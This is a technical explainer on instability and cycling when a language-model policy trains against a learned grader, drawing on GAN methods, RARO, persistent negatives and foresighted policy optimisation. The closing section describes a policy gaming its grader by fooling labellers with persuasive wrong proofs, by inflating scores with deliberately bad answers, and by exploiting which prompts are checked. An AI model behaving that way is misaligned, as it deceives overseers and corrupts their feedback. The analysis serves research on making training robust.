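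| Penalty weight c | Simultaneous updates | Alternating updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Grows 145-fold | Stays about the same |
| 0.05 | Grows 12-fold | Shrinks to 8% |
| 0.1 | Stays about the same | Shrinks to 0.7% |
| 0.2 | Shrinks to 0.7% | Shrinks to 0.004% |

These weights can't be used as values for β in a real run, because the threshold depends on how strongly the players affect each other. If the payoff is kxy, simultaneous updates need a penalty above 0.1k².

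A real reference model also isn't usually at the equilibrium. If the penalty pulls x toward 3, x still settles at 0, but y settles at 3c instead of 0. The grader has to keep a nonzero slope to hold the policy away from its reference. If the grader also has a penalty, the policy settles somewhere between the target and the reference.

In larger games, a penalty on one side may not be enough to stop cycling. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) study a policy with a KL penalty whose opponent is a set of weights on safety constraints. Each weight rises when the policy violates the corresponding constraint. The standard convergence guarantee needs curvature on both sides, but the payoff is linear in the weights, so they warn that ordinary updates may not converge even when the equilibrium is unique.

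### Why a GAN overshoots its target

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, found the same motion in a minimal GAN, the Dirac-GAN. All the real data sit at 0. The generator always outputs a single number θ, and the discriminator's score is a straight line through zero with slope ψ. With the original GAN loss, the objective near equilibrium is ψθ/2 plus a constant, which is the bilinear game scaled by one half. Simultaneous updates move away from the equilibrium at any learning rate, and alternating updates circled it with no sign of convergence. Timescale separation didn't help.

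The discriminator's slope causes the overshoot. While the generator is on one side of the data, the slope steepens and pushes it toward the data. The slope is steepest when the generator reaches the data, so the generator moves past it, and only then does the slope begin to fall. A generator that starts exactly on the data will still move off it if the slope isn't zero. The real and generated points then get the same score whatever the line's slope, so the discriminator's loss doesn't push the slope toward zero.

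A policy that pads its answers to look more expert can overshoot in the same way. The grader's preference for length keeps growing until the policy's answers are as long as the experts'. The policy then keeps lengthening its answers until training on enough overlong ones reverses the grader's preference.

The Dirac-GAN is an extreme case because its real data never vary. When expert and policy answers overlap, a grader that gives the shared answers different scores will often misjudge who wrote them, which raises its loss. This added loss acts like a penalty on y. Mescheder and colleagues cite an earlier proof that unregularised GANs converge locally, under some further assumptions, when the two distributions have the same support. Text can come close to the Dirac case, though, because many datasets have only one expert answer per prompt.

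A grader with enough capacity shouldn't cycle in this way if it is fitted to reliable quality labels. Cycling like this requires the grader's target to shift against the policy as the policy changes, and the correct score of a proof doesn't change when the policy writes more proofs like it. If such a run appears to cycle, the more likely cause is that the grader is forgetting what it learned or lacks the capacity to retain it.

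### Gradient penalties and the relativistic loss

The remedy that Mescheder and colleagues recommend is to penalise the discriminator's slope directly, by adding

(γ/2) × the average of ‖∇D(x)‖²

to its loss. The average can run over real samples (a penalty known as R1) or generated ones (R2). In the Dirac-GAN both reduce to γψ²/2, the same quadratic penalty as before but on the other player. Any positive γ then gives local convergence at small enough learning rates, and at γ = 1 the rotation disappears. They proved local convergence for more general GANs too, provided that the game is realizable and training starts near the equilibrium.

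The penalty has to pull the discriminator's slope toward zero. WGAN-GP, a popular alternative, pulls it toward 1, so the discriminator keeps moving the generator after it has reached the data, and the Dirac-GAN doesn't converge.

Gradient penalties don't transfer directly to text. A developer can compute the slope of a grader's score with respect to the vectors that represent words, but the policy doesn't use that slope, because it learns from score differences between whole answers. The nearest equivalent is probably a penalty on those differences, such as (γ/2)(r(expert answer) − r(policy answer))² added to the grader's loss. This penalty follows from the toy game and still needs to be tested in an experiment.

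Standard GRPO would partly undo such a penalty, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any uniform shrinking of the score differences. Even if the grader became almost flat near the equilibrium, the policy would still take full-sized steps. Developers who rely on the grader becoming flat should therefore drop that division.

Recent GANs also use a relativistic loss, which scores a real sample against a generated one instead of scoring each alone. *The relativistic discriminator* (2018) introduced the idea, and Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues combined it with both gradient penalties in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025). They proved that the relativistic loss alone doesn't always converge under gradient descent, and that adding either penalty makes it converge locally.

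In practice they needed both penalties. They trained small networks on StackedMNIST, a set of images with 1,000 equally common types:

| Loss | Types of image produced |
|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, R1 only | Training diverged |
| Relativistic loss, R1 only | Training diverged |
| Ordinary loss, R1 and R2 | 693 |
| Relativistic loss, R1 and R2 | 1,000 |

With R1 alone, the discriminator's gradient exploded on generated samples, where R1 does not penalise it. The local theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that the networks start near equilibrium, which is rarely true early in training. This suggests that a regulariser for a text grader should cover the policy's answers as well as the experts'.

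The new loss accounts for only a small part of the improvement in image quality. On a dataset of faces, the loss lowered the error measure from 12.46 to 11.65, and modern network designs then lowered it to 7.05.

The relativistic loss is the pairwise loss that text graders already use in preference reward models, with the expert's answer as the winner and the policy's as the loser. It changes what the grader learns. But if the grader scores each answer separately, subtracting the expert's score from the policy's reward has no effect under GRPO, because the same score is subtracted from every answer in a group and cancels when GRPO compares them.

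### Optimistic and extragradient steps

A different approach leaves the losses alone and changes the updates. Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, use the last two gradients to anticipate the next one:

new x = x − 2η × (current gradient) + η × (previous gradient),

where η is the step size. The y player does the same with the signs reversed. If the opponent's last move changed the gradient, the update assumes that the change will continue. In the game f = xy with η = 0.1, the distance from equilibrium now shrinks by about 0.5% per update instead of growing by 0.5%.

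In their examples, when a generator only had to learn the mean of a normal distribution, ordinary gradient steps cycled around the correct value, while optimistic steps converged to it. Nesterov momentum, extra discriminator steps and a WGAN-GP penalty made the cycles smaller but did not eliminate them. On synthetic DNA sequences, optimistic training consistently ended closer to the true distribution.

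In the extragradient method, which the mathematician Galina Korpelevich proposed in 1976, both players take a trial step using an ordinary update, measure the gradients there, and apply those gradients from their original position. From (1, 0), the trial step reaches (1, 0.1), and the gradients there produce a real step to (0.99, 0.1), which is slightly closer to equilibrium. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) reviews proofs that both methods converge at an exponential rate on bilinear games. Unrolling also looks ahead, but it differentiates through the opponent's future updates.

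Neither method requires differentiating through words, so both can work with an ordinary policy gradient. Optimism requires almost nothing beyond storing the previous gradient, but it amplifies noise. If successive gradients have independent errors of equal size, the error in each update is about 2.2 (√5) times the error in a single gradient. Daskalakis and colleagues found that optimistic steps stayed stable with sampled gradients as long as the batches were reasonably large.

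Optimism also relies on the game staying the same between updates. *On the Last-iterate Convergence in Time-varying Zero-sum Games* (2023) constructs a game whose payoffs change sign at every step. Extragradient converges in this game, but optimistic updates diverge from some starting points at any step size, because the previous gradient comes from the opposite game and the correction points the wrong way. Language-model training uses new prompts at every step, which changes the game less drastically but raises the same concern. Extragradient can compute both of its gradients on the same batch of prompts, so the game doesn't change between them.

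In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) tested extragradient steps on a language model with 2 billion parameters. Both players in their game are policies, and a fixed preference model judges their answers. The game is symmetric, so a single network can play both sides. Zhou, Fazel and Du proved that with a KL penalty the latest policy converges exponentially to the equilibrium, or to a neighbourhood of it when the updates are noisy. The proof covers a policy with a separate parameter for every answer.

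After training with extragradient steps, the model beat the reference model in 77.4% of comparisons, against 72.9% for the best rival method. Each update required two gradient computations. In small simulations, the advantage over a plain method nearly vanished when the KL penalty was large, which is consistent with the toy game, where a strong penalty damps the motion by itself. The preference model stayed fixed during the run, so the result is better evidence for using extragradient steps on language models than for using them in co-training.

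*Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (2018) shows that alternating updates on a bilinear game diverge with positive momentum but converge with a suitable negative value. Huang and colleagues use no momentum. Most optimisers for language models use positive momentum by default, so setting it to zero for the grader is easy to try when a run oscillates.

### Averaging over past players

The average position in a cycle can be close to the equilibrium even when no single position is. If alternating updates with step size 0.1 start at a distance of 1 from the equilibrium, the average of 1,000 successive values of x is within about 0.02 of zero.

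Averaging the weights of neural networks has no such guarantee, as Daskalakis and colleagues note, because the loss isn't convex in one player's weights and concave in the other's. Mixing the policies' outputs is sounder. A developer could do this by keeping every past policy and picking one at random for each prompt, but Zhou and colleagues consider it impractical to store and run so many language models.

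Mixing works better when the policies are small. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write both game-playing policies and the environments that test them, all as short Python programs. It keeps every program, measures each policy in each environment, and solves for the mixture of policies with the best worst-case result. Keeping only the latest policy led to failures in environments that earlier policies had solved.

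For a grader, the same idea works with stored samples of the old policies' answers instead of the policies themselves, and text takes up very little space. A *replay buffer* stores these answers and mixes them into the grader's training data.

### RARO: a critic with a replay buffer

*Escaping the Verifier* (ICML 2026) gives the clearest evidence on cycling between a language-model policy and a learned grader. Its method, RARO, trains a model to reason using only questions and expert answers. The same weights serve as both policy and critic. As the policy, the model reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, it compares the expert's answer with the policy's, reasoning before it either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie.

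On the mathematics tasks, the rewards are:

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

A critic that guesses at random gets 0.5 on average and gets 0.55 for declaring a tie, so it does better to declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure. This gives the policy a steady reward when the two answers are hard to tell apart. But the rewards no longer add up to a constant, because the two roles together get 1.15 for a tie and 1 for any other verdict. If the critic always declares a tie, the policy gets 0.6 for every answer and has nothing to learn from.

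RARO draws half of the critic's training pairs from the current batch and half from a buffer of all the policy's past answers. The policy trains only on new answers. RARO uses GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, and adds a small KL penalty.

The table compares it with reinforcement learning from a verifier, a program that checks answers. In Countdown, the task is to write an arithmetic expression that equals 24, and DeepMath is a collection of harder mathematics problems. The third column gives the best score among the other methods that had no verifier.

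| Task and model size | Before training | Best alternative | RARO | True verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.4% | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

RARO achieved nearly all of the improvement from training with a verifier on Countdown, and between 55% and 60% of it on DeepMath. It needed more training steps than verifier training did on Countdown, and each step took 15% to 32% longer. On poetry, where no verifier exists, the largest model's poems beat the human originals in 25.0% of comparisons judged by GPT-5, compared with 5.9% for the best alternative.

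The researchers then removed one component at a time, using the smallest model on DeepMath:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic doesn't reason before its verdict | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the smallest drops could be chance. Removing the buffer did the most damage. After about 300 steps the critic's reward began to swing sharply, and the critic eventually declared a tie by default, so the policy stopped improving. The researchers attribute this to the policy rotating through tricks that the critic had learned to catch and then forgotten.

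A collapse into ties can have causes other than cycling. Removing the critic's reasoning also led it eventually to declare a tie every time, because it could no longer tell the answers apart. A high rate of ties isn't always a bad sign, either. In the healthy run, the critic declared a tie about 70% of the time after 150 steps, and the remaining verdicts gave the policy enough to learn from.

The buffer didn't remove every oscillation. On poetry, both roles' rewards kept swinging under the full method, as did the score on held-out prompts, though that score trended upward. The researchers leave open whether this was harmful instability or movement among equally good styles. Both are plausible, since poems can differ in many ways without differing in quality.

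### What a pairwise discriminator learns

A formula for the ideal discriminator shows why its scores swing as the policy changes. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, start from the pairwise discriminator in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, which learns to score a teacher's answer above a student's. Let τ(y) be the probability that the teacher writes answer y, and q(y) the probability of y among the student answers that the discriminator trains on. They proved that the best possible score is

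r(y) = log(τ(y) / q(y)) + a constant for each prompt,

if the number of possible answers is finite and both probabilities are always positive.

Two answers, A and B, are enough to see why. If d is the score of A minus the score of B, the part of the loss that depends on d is

τ(A)q(B) log(1 + e^(−d)) + τ(B)q(A) log(1 + e^d),

and its minimum is at e^d = τ(A)q(B) / (τ(B)q(A)). The score therefore measures how much more often the teacher writes an answer than the student does. It contains no separate judgement of quality, so the same answer can earn a high score one week and a low one the next.

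In Ma and colleagues' example, the teacher writes A 80% of the time and the student writes it 20% of the time. The teacher's odds of writing A are 16 times the student's, so the ideal score gap is log 16, or about 2.77.

Whether the policy overshoots then depends on how far it moves before the next grader update. Suppose it trains all the way to its best response, with a KL penalty toward its current self. Its odds of writing A rise by a factor of exp(2.77/β), which takes it to the teacher's 80% at β = 1 but to 98.5% at β = 0.5. In the second case, the policy now writes A more often than the teacher does, so the retrained discriminator penalizes A, and the next round takes the policy back to its starting 20%. With β below 0.5, the swings grow each round. Real runs avoid this extreme because they take much smaller steps.

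### Persistent negatives and the cost of old data

Ma and colleagues keep a pool of the 4,096 most recent comparisons and draw half of each discriminator batch from it. In their example, recent students wrote A half of the time, so using the pool raises the share of A among the student answers in the batch from 20% to 35%. The score gap then falls from 2.77 to 2.01. At β = 0.5, the policy would overshoot less, jumping to 93% instead of 98.5%.

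They trained students of 7 and 8 billion parameters on answers from GPT-5 Chat. Old comparisons replaced new ones, so both methods used the same number of discriminator examples. Three judge models scored the results on four sets of prompts, on a scale where 50 means equal to the reference answers. The pool raised the average score over the four sets by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the student and the judge. The pool scored higher in all 24 individual comparisons, but these share prompts and answers, so they aren't independent tests.

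In one pair of runs, Ma and colleagues also tracked how often the discriminator ranked the teacher's answer above a new student answer, just before each of 748 updates:

| | New answers only | Half from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.894 | 0.903 |
| Standard deviation over time | 0.087 | 0.068 |
| Lowest accuracy | 0.414 | 0.461 |
| Dips below 0.5 | 6 | 1 |

During a dip below 0.5, the student's newest answers outscore the teacher's more than half the time, as they would after an overshoot. The drop from six dips to one is encouraging, but it comes from a single pair of runs. Each discriminator also scored a different student's answers, so we can't tell from the curves whether the discriminator became steadier.

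Training the discriminator on old answers biases it. It stops rewarding A when the mixture of old and new answers matches the teacher, but the current policy may not match the teacher at that point. Suppose the pool of old answers stayed at 50% A. Even if the current policy produced only A, the mixture would be 75% A, below the teacher's 80%, so the discriminator would keep rewarding A however far the policy overshot.

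Refreshing the pool limits this problem. Ma and colleagues' pool covers about the last 16 steps, so if the policy stops changing, the pool soon matches it and the bias disappears. They proved that old data make the learned reward more accurate when the reduction in its variance exceeds the square of the bias. The theorem assumes that old data reduce the variance, and they didn't measure the reduction or the bias during training.

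Training on old data also delays the grader's response to the policy, which worsens true cycling. In the game f = xy with simultaneous updates, suppose half of the y player's gradient comes from the value of x eight updates earlier. The distance from equilibrium then grows by about 2% per update instead of 0.5%. A buffer helps when the grader could detect all of the policy's earlier exploits at once but has forgotten how to detect some of them. RARO's improvement with a buffer therefore suggests that forgetting was a large part of its problem.

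### Tell cycling from forgetting and noise

The reward curve alone isn't enough to tell these causes apart. In the bilinear game, the payoff xy peaks twice on every trip around the equilibrium, once when x and y are both positive and once when both are negative. A reward that returns to its old level may come from the opposite behaviour, such as answers that are too long instead of too short. The developer needs to log measurable features of the answers, such as length and common phrases, and score a fixed set of saved answers with every new version of the grader.

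| What to log | Cycling proper | Forgetful grader | Ordinary noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the policy's answers | Swing past the target and back at a regular period | Old tricks return after the grader stops catching them | Vary with no regular order |
| Each new grader's scores on saved answers | Reverse about a quarter of a cycle out of step with the policy | Get worse on old tricks while staying accurate on recent ones | Barely change |
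| A copy of the grader trained on the whole history | Can't give the right reward at every stage | Catches old and new tricks together | Agrees with the current grader |

Training the extra copy is the most informative of these tests because it shows whether a single grader could have been right at every stage. In the example with 80% A, none could, since the policy needs more of A at one stage and less at another. Neither could a grader with the capacity to catch only one exploit at a time. A buffer won't fix either case. The developer can instead try smaller policy steps, a stronger KL penalty or extragradient updates, and may need a larger grader if capacity is the problem.

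For a broader check, modelled on the table of results in COvolve, the developer can score answers from every saved policy with every saved grader. If the graders are forgetting, each one catches policies saved shortly before it but misses older ones. The scores need a common baseline, such as a fixed set of expert answers, because the overall level of a pairwise grader's scores can drift.

Ruling out noise starts with estimating how much variation sampling alone would produce. An accuracy of 90% measured on 256 pairs has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so swings of two or three points are weak evidence of cycling. Noise also has no regular period, whereas in a cycle a high value tends to be followed by a low one half a period later.

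If the curves are still ambiguous, the developer can branch the run from a checkpoint and halve both learning rates. In the bilinear game, this lengthens each cycle from 63 updates to about 126, while the timing of sampling noise doesn't change. Forgetting may also slow down, so the test can separate noise from cycling and forgetting but can't distinguish between those two.

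## Let the policy anticipate the grader's next update

Ordinary gradient training treats the other player as fixed, which is why the players in the game f = xy keep overshooting. A policy could instead follow a gradient that accounts for the grader's response. GAN developers compute such a gradient by *unrolling*, which means simulating several future discriminator updates and differentiating through them. This adds a correction to the ordinary gradient. In a GAN, the correction disappears once the discriminator is fully trained, but it usually remains for a grader trained to predict quality, so training that grader for longer can't replace it.

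### How an unrolled GAN works

Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced the method. Let x be the generator's weights, y the discriminator's weights and f(x, y) the GAN objective, which the generator lowers and the discriminator raises. Each training step works as follows:

1. Copy the discriminator.
2. Update the copy K times by gradient ascent on f, keeping the generator fixed. Call the resulting weights y_K.
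3. Update the generator to lower f(x, y_K). The simulated updates depend on x, so the gradient passes back through all of them.
4. Discard the copy and update the real discriminator once.

Metz and colleagues call f(x, y_K) a surrogate objective. At K = 0 it is the ordinary GAN objective. As K grows, it approaches the generator's loss against an optimal discriminator, which is the loss that matters to a generator that commits first. Its gradient is

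∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂y_K)(dy_K/dx).

The ∂f/∂x term treats the discriminator as fixed at y_K. The extra term accounts for how y_K would change if the generator changed. For example, if the generator starts to concentrate on one kind of image, the simulated discriminator lowers its score for that kind, and the extra term counteracts further concentration.

Simply training the discriminator K times before each generator update leaves out the extra term. In the game f = xy with a step size of 0.1, that omission makes the difference between circling and converging. After one simulated update, y_1 = y + 0.1x, so the surrogate objective is xy + 0.1x² and its gradient is y + 0.2x. Half of the 0.2x comes from the extra term. The updates are then

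new x = 0.98x − 0.1y and new y = y + 0.1x,

and the distance from equilibrium shrinks by a factor of about 0.995 per step on average. The table compares this with the alternatives.

| How x responds to y's updates | Average change in distance per step |
|---|---|
| Ignores them (simultaneous updates) | Grows by 0.5% |
| Waits for y to make one real update | None |
| Waits for y to make five real updates | None |
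| Unrolls one update | Shrinks by 0.5% |
| Unrolls five updates | Shrinks by 4.6% |

Extra real updates change the shape of the orbit, but the players keep circling. Metz and colleagues made a similar comparison on a small GAN and found that a generator trained against the updated discriminator without the extra term did worse than one trained with the full gradient.

### Results on image GANs

To measure variety, Metz and colleagues built a dataset in which each image combines three handwritten digits, one per colour channel. This gives 1,000 equally common types of image. Networks of a reasonable size produced all 1,000 without unrolling, so the researchers used smaller ones. The table shows the average number of types the generator produced.

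| Simulated updates (K) | Discriminator a quarter of the generator's size | Discriminator half the generator's size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.6 | 628.0 |
| 1 | 65.4 | 523.6 |
| 5 | 236.4 | 732.0 |
| 10 | 327.2 | 817.4 |

With the larger discriminator, one simulated update produced fewer types than no updates (K = 0), but the K = 0 figure has a standard error of 141, so the difference could be due to chance. A test with randomly coloured digits gave clearer evidence that one update can hurt. The single update made the generated colours match the real ones less well at all three network sizes, and for the smallest networks it roughly doubled the error measure, from 0.073 to 0.142. Metz and colleagues suspect that it introduced oscillations. Five updates did better than none at every size.

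Unrolling helped most when the discriminator was small. Metz and colleagues think this is because unrolling effectively increases the discriminator's capacity, since the simulated copy can react to the generator's current mistakes.

### Why the extra term vanishes in a GAN

The extra term contains ∂f/∂y_K, the slope of the discriminator's own objective. At the discriminator's optimum that slope is zero, so the extra term is zero too. This is an application of a theorem John Danskin published in 1967.

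The game f = xy has no optimal y, because y can always gain by growing. Subtracting y²/2 gives it one, at y = x. With a step size of 0.1, the extra term is then q(1 − q)(x − y), where q = 0.9^K:

| Simulated updates (K) | Extra term as a multiple of (x − y) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.005 |

The term is largest when the simulated discriminator has moved about halfway to its best response. It is small after very few updates, because the discriminator has barely changed, and after very many, because the discriminator cannot improve any further.

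### Why it remains when the grader predicts quality

Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, give the leader's gradient for games in which the two players have different objectives. Let θ be the policy's weights and φ the grader's. The policy raises J(θ, φ), its average score minus any KL penalty, and the grader lowers its prediction error L(θ, φ). If φ\* is the grader's best response, the policy's full gradient is

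∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ\*/dθ), with dφ\*/dθ = −(∂²L/∂φ²)⁻¹ ∂²L/∂φ∂θ.

The steering term is the product with ∂J/∂φ, the effect of the grader's weights on the policy's score. Training the grader to its optimum makes ∂L/∂φ zero. In a zero-sum game, ∂J/∂φ differs from ∂L/∂φ only in sign, so the steering term is zero too. When the grader minimises prediction error, J and L are different functions, and ∂J/∂φ can be nonzero even at the grader's optimum.

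Suppose a grader can't tell correct proofs from plausible wrong ones, so it gives both the same score. It is trained on labels of 1 for correct proofs and 0 for wrong ones. If 30% of the policy's proofs are correct, a score of 0.3 minimizes its squared error. Both kinds of proof earn the same reward, so the policy's ordinary gradient is zero, however long the grader trains. But if the share of correct proofs rises to 31%, the refitted score rises to 0.31, so a policy that anticipates the refit has an incentive to write more correct proofs.

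GAN practice therefore fails to carry over here. Fast updates can stand in for unrolling in a GAN, but not for the steering term.

Some GANs have the same problem. Fiez and colleagues note that many GAN losses aren't exactly zero-sum, because developers add regularisation or change the losses to make training work better. The common generator loss −log D is one such change. In their theory, every stable point of training with the leader's full gradient is a local Stackelberg equilibrium if the game is zero-sum, but training in a general-sum game can settle at a stable point that is not an equilibrium.

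### The steering term as an extra reward

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, worked out the steering term for a policy whose reward model retrains on its answers. They showed that following the full gradient is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with a different reward for each answer:

effective reward = r(x, y) + ⟨ḡ, I(x, y)⟩,

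where x is now a prompt, y is an answer and r is the grader's score. The formula has two new quantities:

- **I(x, y)** is the answer's *influence function*, a tool from statistics. It measures how the grader's weights would shift if its training data contained slightly more of this answer. It equals −H⁻¹∇ℓ(x, y), where ℓ is the grader's loss on the answer and H is the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) of its total loss.
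- **ḡ** is the average gradient of the policy's scores with respect to the grader's weights. It measures how a shift in those weights would change the policy's average reward.

Their inner product estimates how much the policy would gain, through the grader's next fit, by writing the answer more often. Since the result is a reward, no gradient has to pass through the words, so it isn't a problem that text is discrete.

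In the example with proofs, ḡ and H are both 1, and an answer's influence is its label minus s. The effective reward is 0.3 + 0.7 = 1 for a correct proof and 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 for a wrong one. These rewards equal the true labels, even though the grader can't distinguish correct proofs from wrong ones.

The match arises because any grader that minimises squared error and can freely add a constant to all its scores will, once fitted, have an average score equal to the average label on its training data. If that data consists of the policy's current answers, a policy that fully anticipates the fit maximises its average label minus the KL penalty. The same holds for a grader that outputs a probability and trains on log loss, but not for one trained on a pairwise loss, because the added constant cancels. Anticipating the fit therefore makes the policy pursue good labels instead of the grader's mistakes,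 but it can't improve on the labels.

### Alignment collapse

Training that leaves out the steering term can end up far from the Stackelberg equilibrium, because the policy exploits answers that the grader overrates and the grader then retrains on the resulting data. Gauthier and colleagues call this *alignment collapse*.

They demonstrated it first with a simple grader and actions made of 50 numbers, only three of which affected true quality. A version with a single number and the same constants shows the mechanism. Let y be the length of an answer and let its quality be

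U(y) = 10 exp(−0.3(y − 2)²),

which peaks at 10 when y = 2. The grader's score is wy, so it can only treat length as uniformly good or uniformly bad. The policy also pays a cost of 0.1y², which stands in for a KL penalty.

After each refit, the grader's score is exactly right for the policy's current answer. But w is positive, so longer answers score higher, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers until the cost stops it at y = 3.96, where their quality is only 3.1. A policy that anticipates the refit expects a score of U(y) at length y, rather than wy with the current w. It stops at y = 1.94, where the quality is 9.99.

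In this example, each refit corrects the score of the current answer, but the grader then overrates slightly longer ones. Gauthier and colleagues describe the same kind of pattern in their appendix, where the policy has moved on by the time the grader corrects an error. They also describe retraining as reinforcing the errors that the policy exploits, which is a little misleading when the labels are accurate.

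The problem depends heavily on what the grader can represent, and also on how much data is stored. In a second simulation, each action was a list of ten numbers and the grader was a neural network with two hidden layers. With 32 units per layer, ordinary training ended far from the best action. With 256, the collapse largely disappeared without any steering term. Increasing the replay buffer from one sample to 500 didn't reliably help, but keeping the whole history brought ordinary training close to the best action even with the smaller grader.

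These results fit the formula. With squared error, an answer's influence is proportional to the gap between its score and its label. The steering term is therefore zero when the grader scores the policy's answers without error. Anticipation matters most when the grader is too limited to be accurate. Unrolling likewise helped GANs most when the discriminator was small.

### Foresighted policy optimisation

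Gauthier and colleagues' remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds γ times the steering term to each answer's reward. Computing the exact term requires inverting H, so they simplify it in three ways. They replace H with the identity matrix, they replace ḡ, which averages over all answers, with the gradient of the answer's own score, and they use the grader's current weights instead of its best response. For a grader with squared error, the correction becomes

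−(r(x, y) − U(x, y)) × ‖∇r(x, y)‖²,

where U is the true quality and ∇r is the gradient of the score with respect to the grader's weights. The policy loses reward for answers that the grader overrates and gains reward for answers that it underrates.

Replacing H with the identity corresponds to unrolling one plain gradient step of the grader, which gives the same steering term with the grader's learning rate in place of H⁻¹. This part of FPO is therefore the counterpart of a GAN with K = 1, with γ in place of the learning rate.

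This "relaxed" correction requires the true quality of every answer it adjusts, and a developer who has that information could use it directly as the reward. The correction already does this when γ‖∇r‖² equals 1, because the grader's score cancels and the total reward is U. Gauthier and colleagues' simulations gave FPO the true quality of each sampled action. The simulations show that the correction points in a useful direction, but the comparison with ordinary training is uneven because the ordinary policy never received U as a reward.

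A second version, the "lookahead" correction, doesn't need those labels. It uses the change in the grader's score since its previous update:

r_new(x, y) − r_old(x, y).

If the grader has just lowered an answer's score, it was probably overrating that answer, and the correction lowers the reward further. Developers still need labels to train the grader, but they don't need them to score each new answer.

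Despite its name, the lookahead correction extrapolates from the past, much like the optimistic updates that damp cycling.

### The Llama experiments

Gauthier and colleagues also tested FPO on a small language model. The policy was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and the grader was a DeBERTa reward model with only its final scoring layer trainable. In each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight answers of up to 32 tokens to one prompt. It then trained to imitate the answer whose score, including any correction, was highest. The grader trained on a comparison between that answer and one from a frozen copy of Llama, using the pairwise version of each correction.

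After training, the policies answered the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared their answers.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
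| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The relaxed version's large lead is hard to interpret because it had more information. It used simulated preference labels for all eight answers at every step, or 4,000 in total, while ordinary training used labels for only the 500 selected answers.

The lookahead version offers a fairer comparison, but its lead is small. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method had only one training run, so the test doesn't account for variation between runs. The estimate behind the correction seems to work. In 92.7% of cases, it matched the simulated labels on whether the grader was overconfident. The correction changed which answer the policy learned from in 45% of steps.

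The simulated labels are a larger concern. The frozen copy of Llama supplied them by rating how predictable each answer was, so "true quality" in this experiment means likelihood under the starting model. The relaxed correction directly rewards this likelihood, so it probably works much like a KL penalty. Relaxed FPO may have won partly by changing the policy less, but Gauthier and colleagues didn't compare the trained policies with the starting model to check.

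Caution may also explain some of the wins, because the judge was instructed to punish confident false statements. In the published examples, the relaxed policy often declined to answer. When asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, it said it couldn't provide information, while the other two policies correctly answered that none do.

### When anticipation rewards the wrong behaviour

A policy that anticipates the grader's next update can gain by writing better answers or by corrupting that update. The simplest way to corrupt it is to fool the people who supply the labels.

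Suppose labellers accept 70% of correct but difficult proofs and 90% of persuasive wrong ones, and the grader again gives both kinds the same score. That score doesn't push an ordinary policy toward either kind. If the policy writes equal numbers of each, the fitted score is 0.8. The effective rewards are 0.7 for the correct proofs and 0.9 for the wrong ones, so the steering term pushes the policy toward persuasive errors.

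FPO doesn't prevent this. The relaxed correction takes the labels as true quality, so it also favours the persuasive proofs. The lookahead correction gives both kinds of proof the same adjustment here, because the grader can't distinguish them. If a better grader learned to recognise the persuasive proofs, it would raise their scores to match the labels, and the lookahead correction would add a further bonus for the rise. Gauthier and colleagues' experiments can't reveal this problem, because the same source defines quality and supplies the labels.

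Accurate labels aren't always enough either. Suppose a grader gives detailed answers a score of w and terse ones a score of −w, where w is its only adjustable parameter. The correct scores are 0.2 for detailed answers and −1 for terse ones.

| Share of terse answers | Fitted w | Policy's average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1/8 | 0.3 | 0.225 | 0.05 |

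The terrible terse answers raise the score of every detailed answer, because the grader has to raise w to fit the terse answers' low labels. A policy that follows the exact steering term settles at one terse answer in eight, while an ordinary policy writes only detailed answers and does better. The earlier argument about average labels doesn't apply because this grader can't add a constant to its scores. If it could, it would fit both kinds of answer perfectly, and the policy would gain nothing from the terse ones.

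Relaxed FPO avoids this problem because it accounts only for how training on an answer would change that answer's own score. The grader overrates the terse answers, so they lose reward. In this case, the crude approximation is safer than the exact term.

A similar problem can arise if labellers check only some prompts and the policy can recognise which ones. Good answers on those prompts would raise the grader's scores on the unchecked prompts, whatever the policy wrote there. Developers can reduce this risk by waiting until the policy has answered and then choosing at random which prompts to label.

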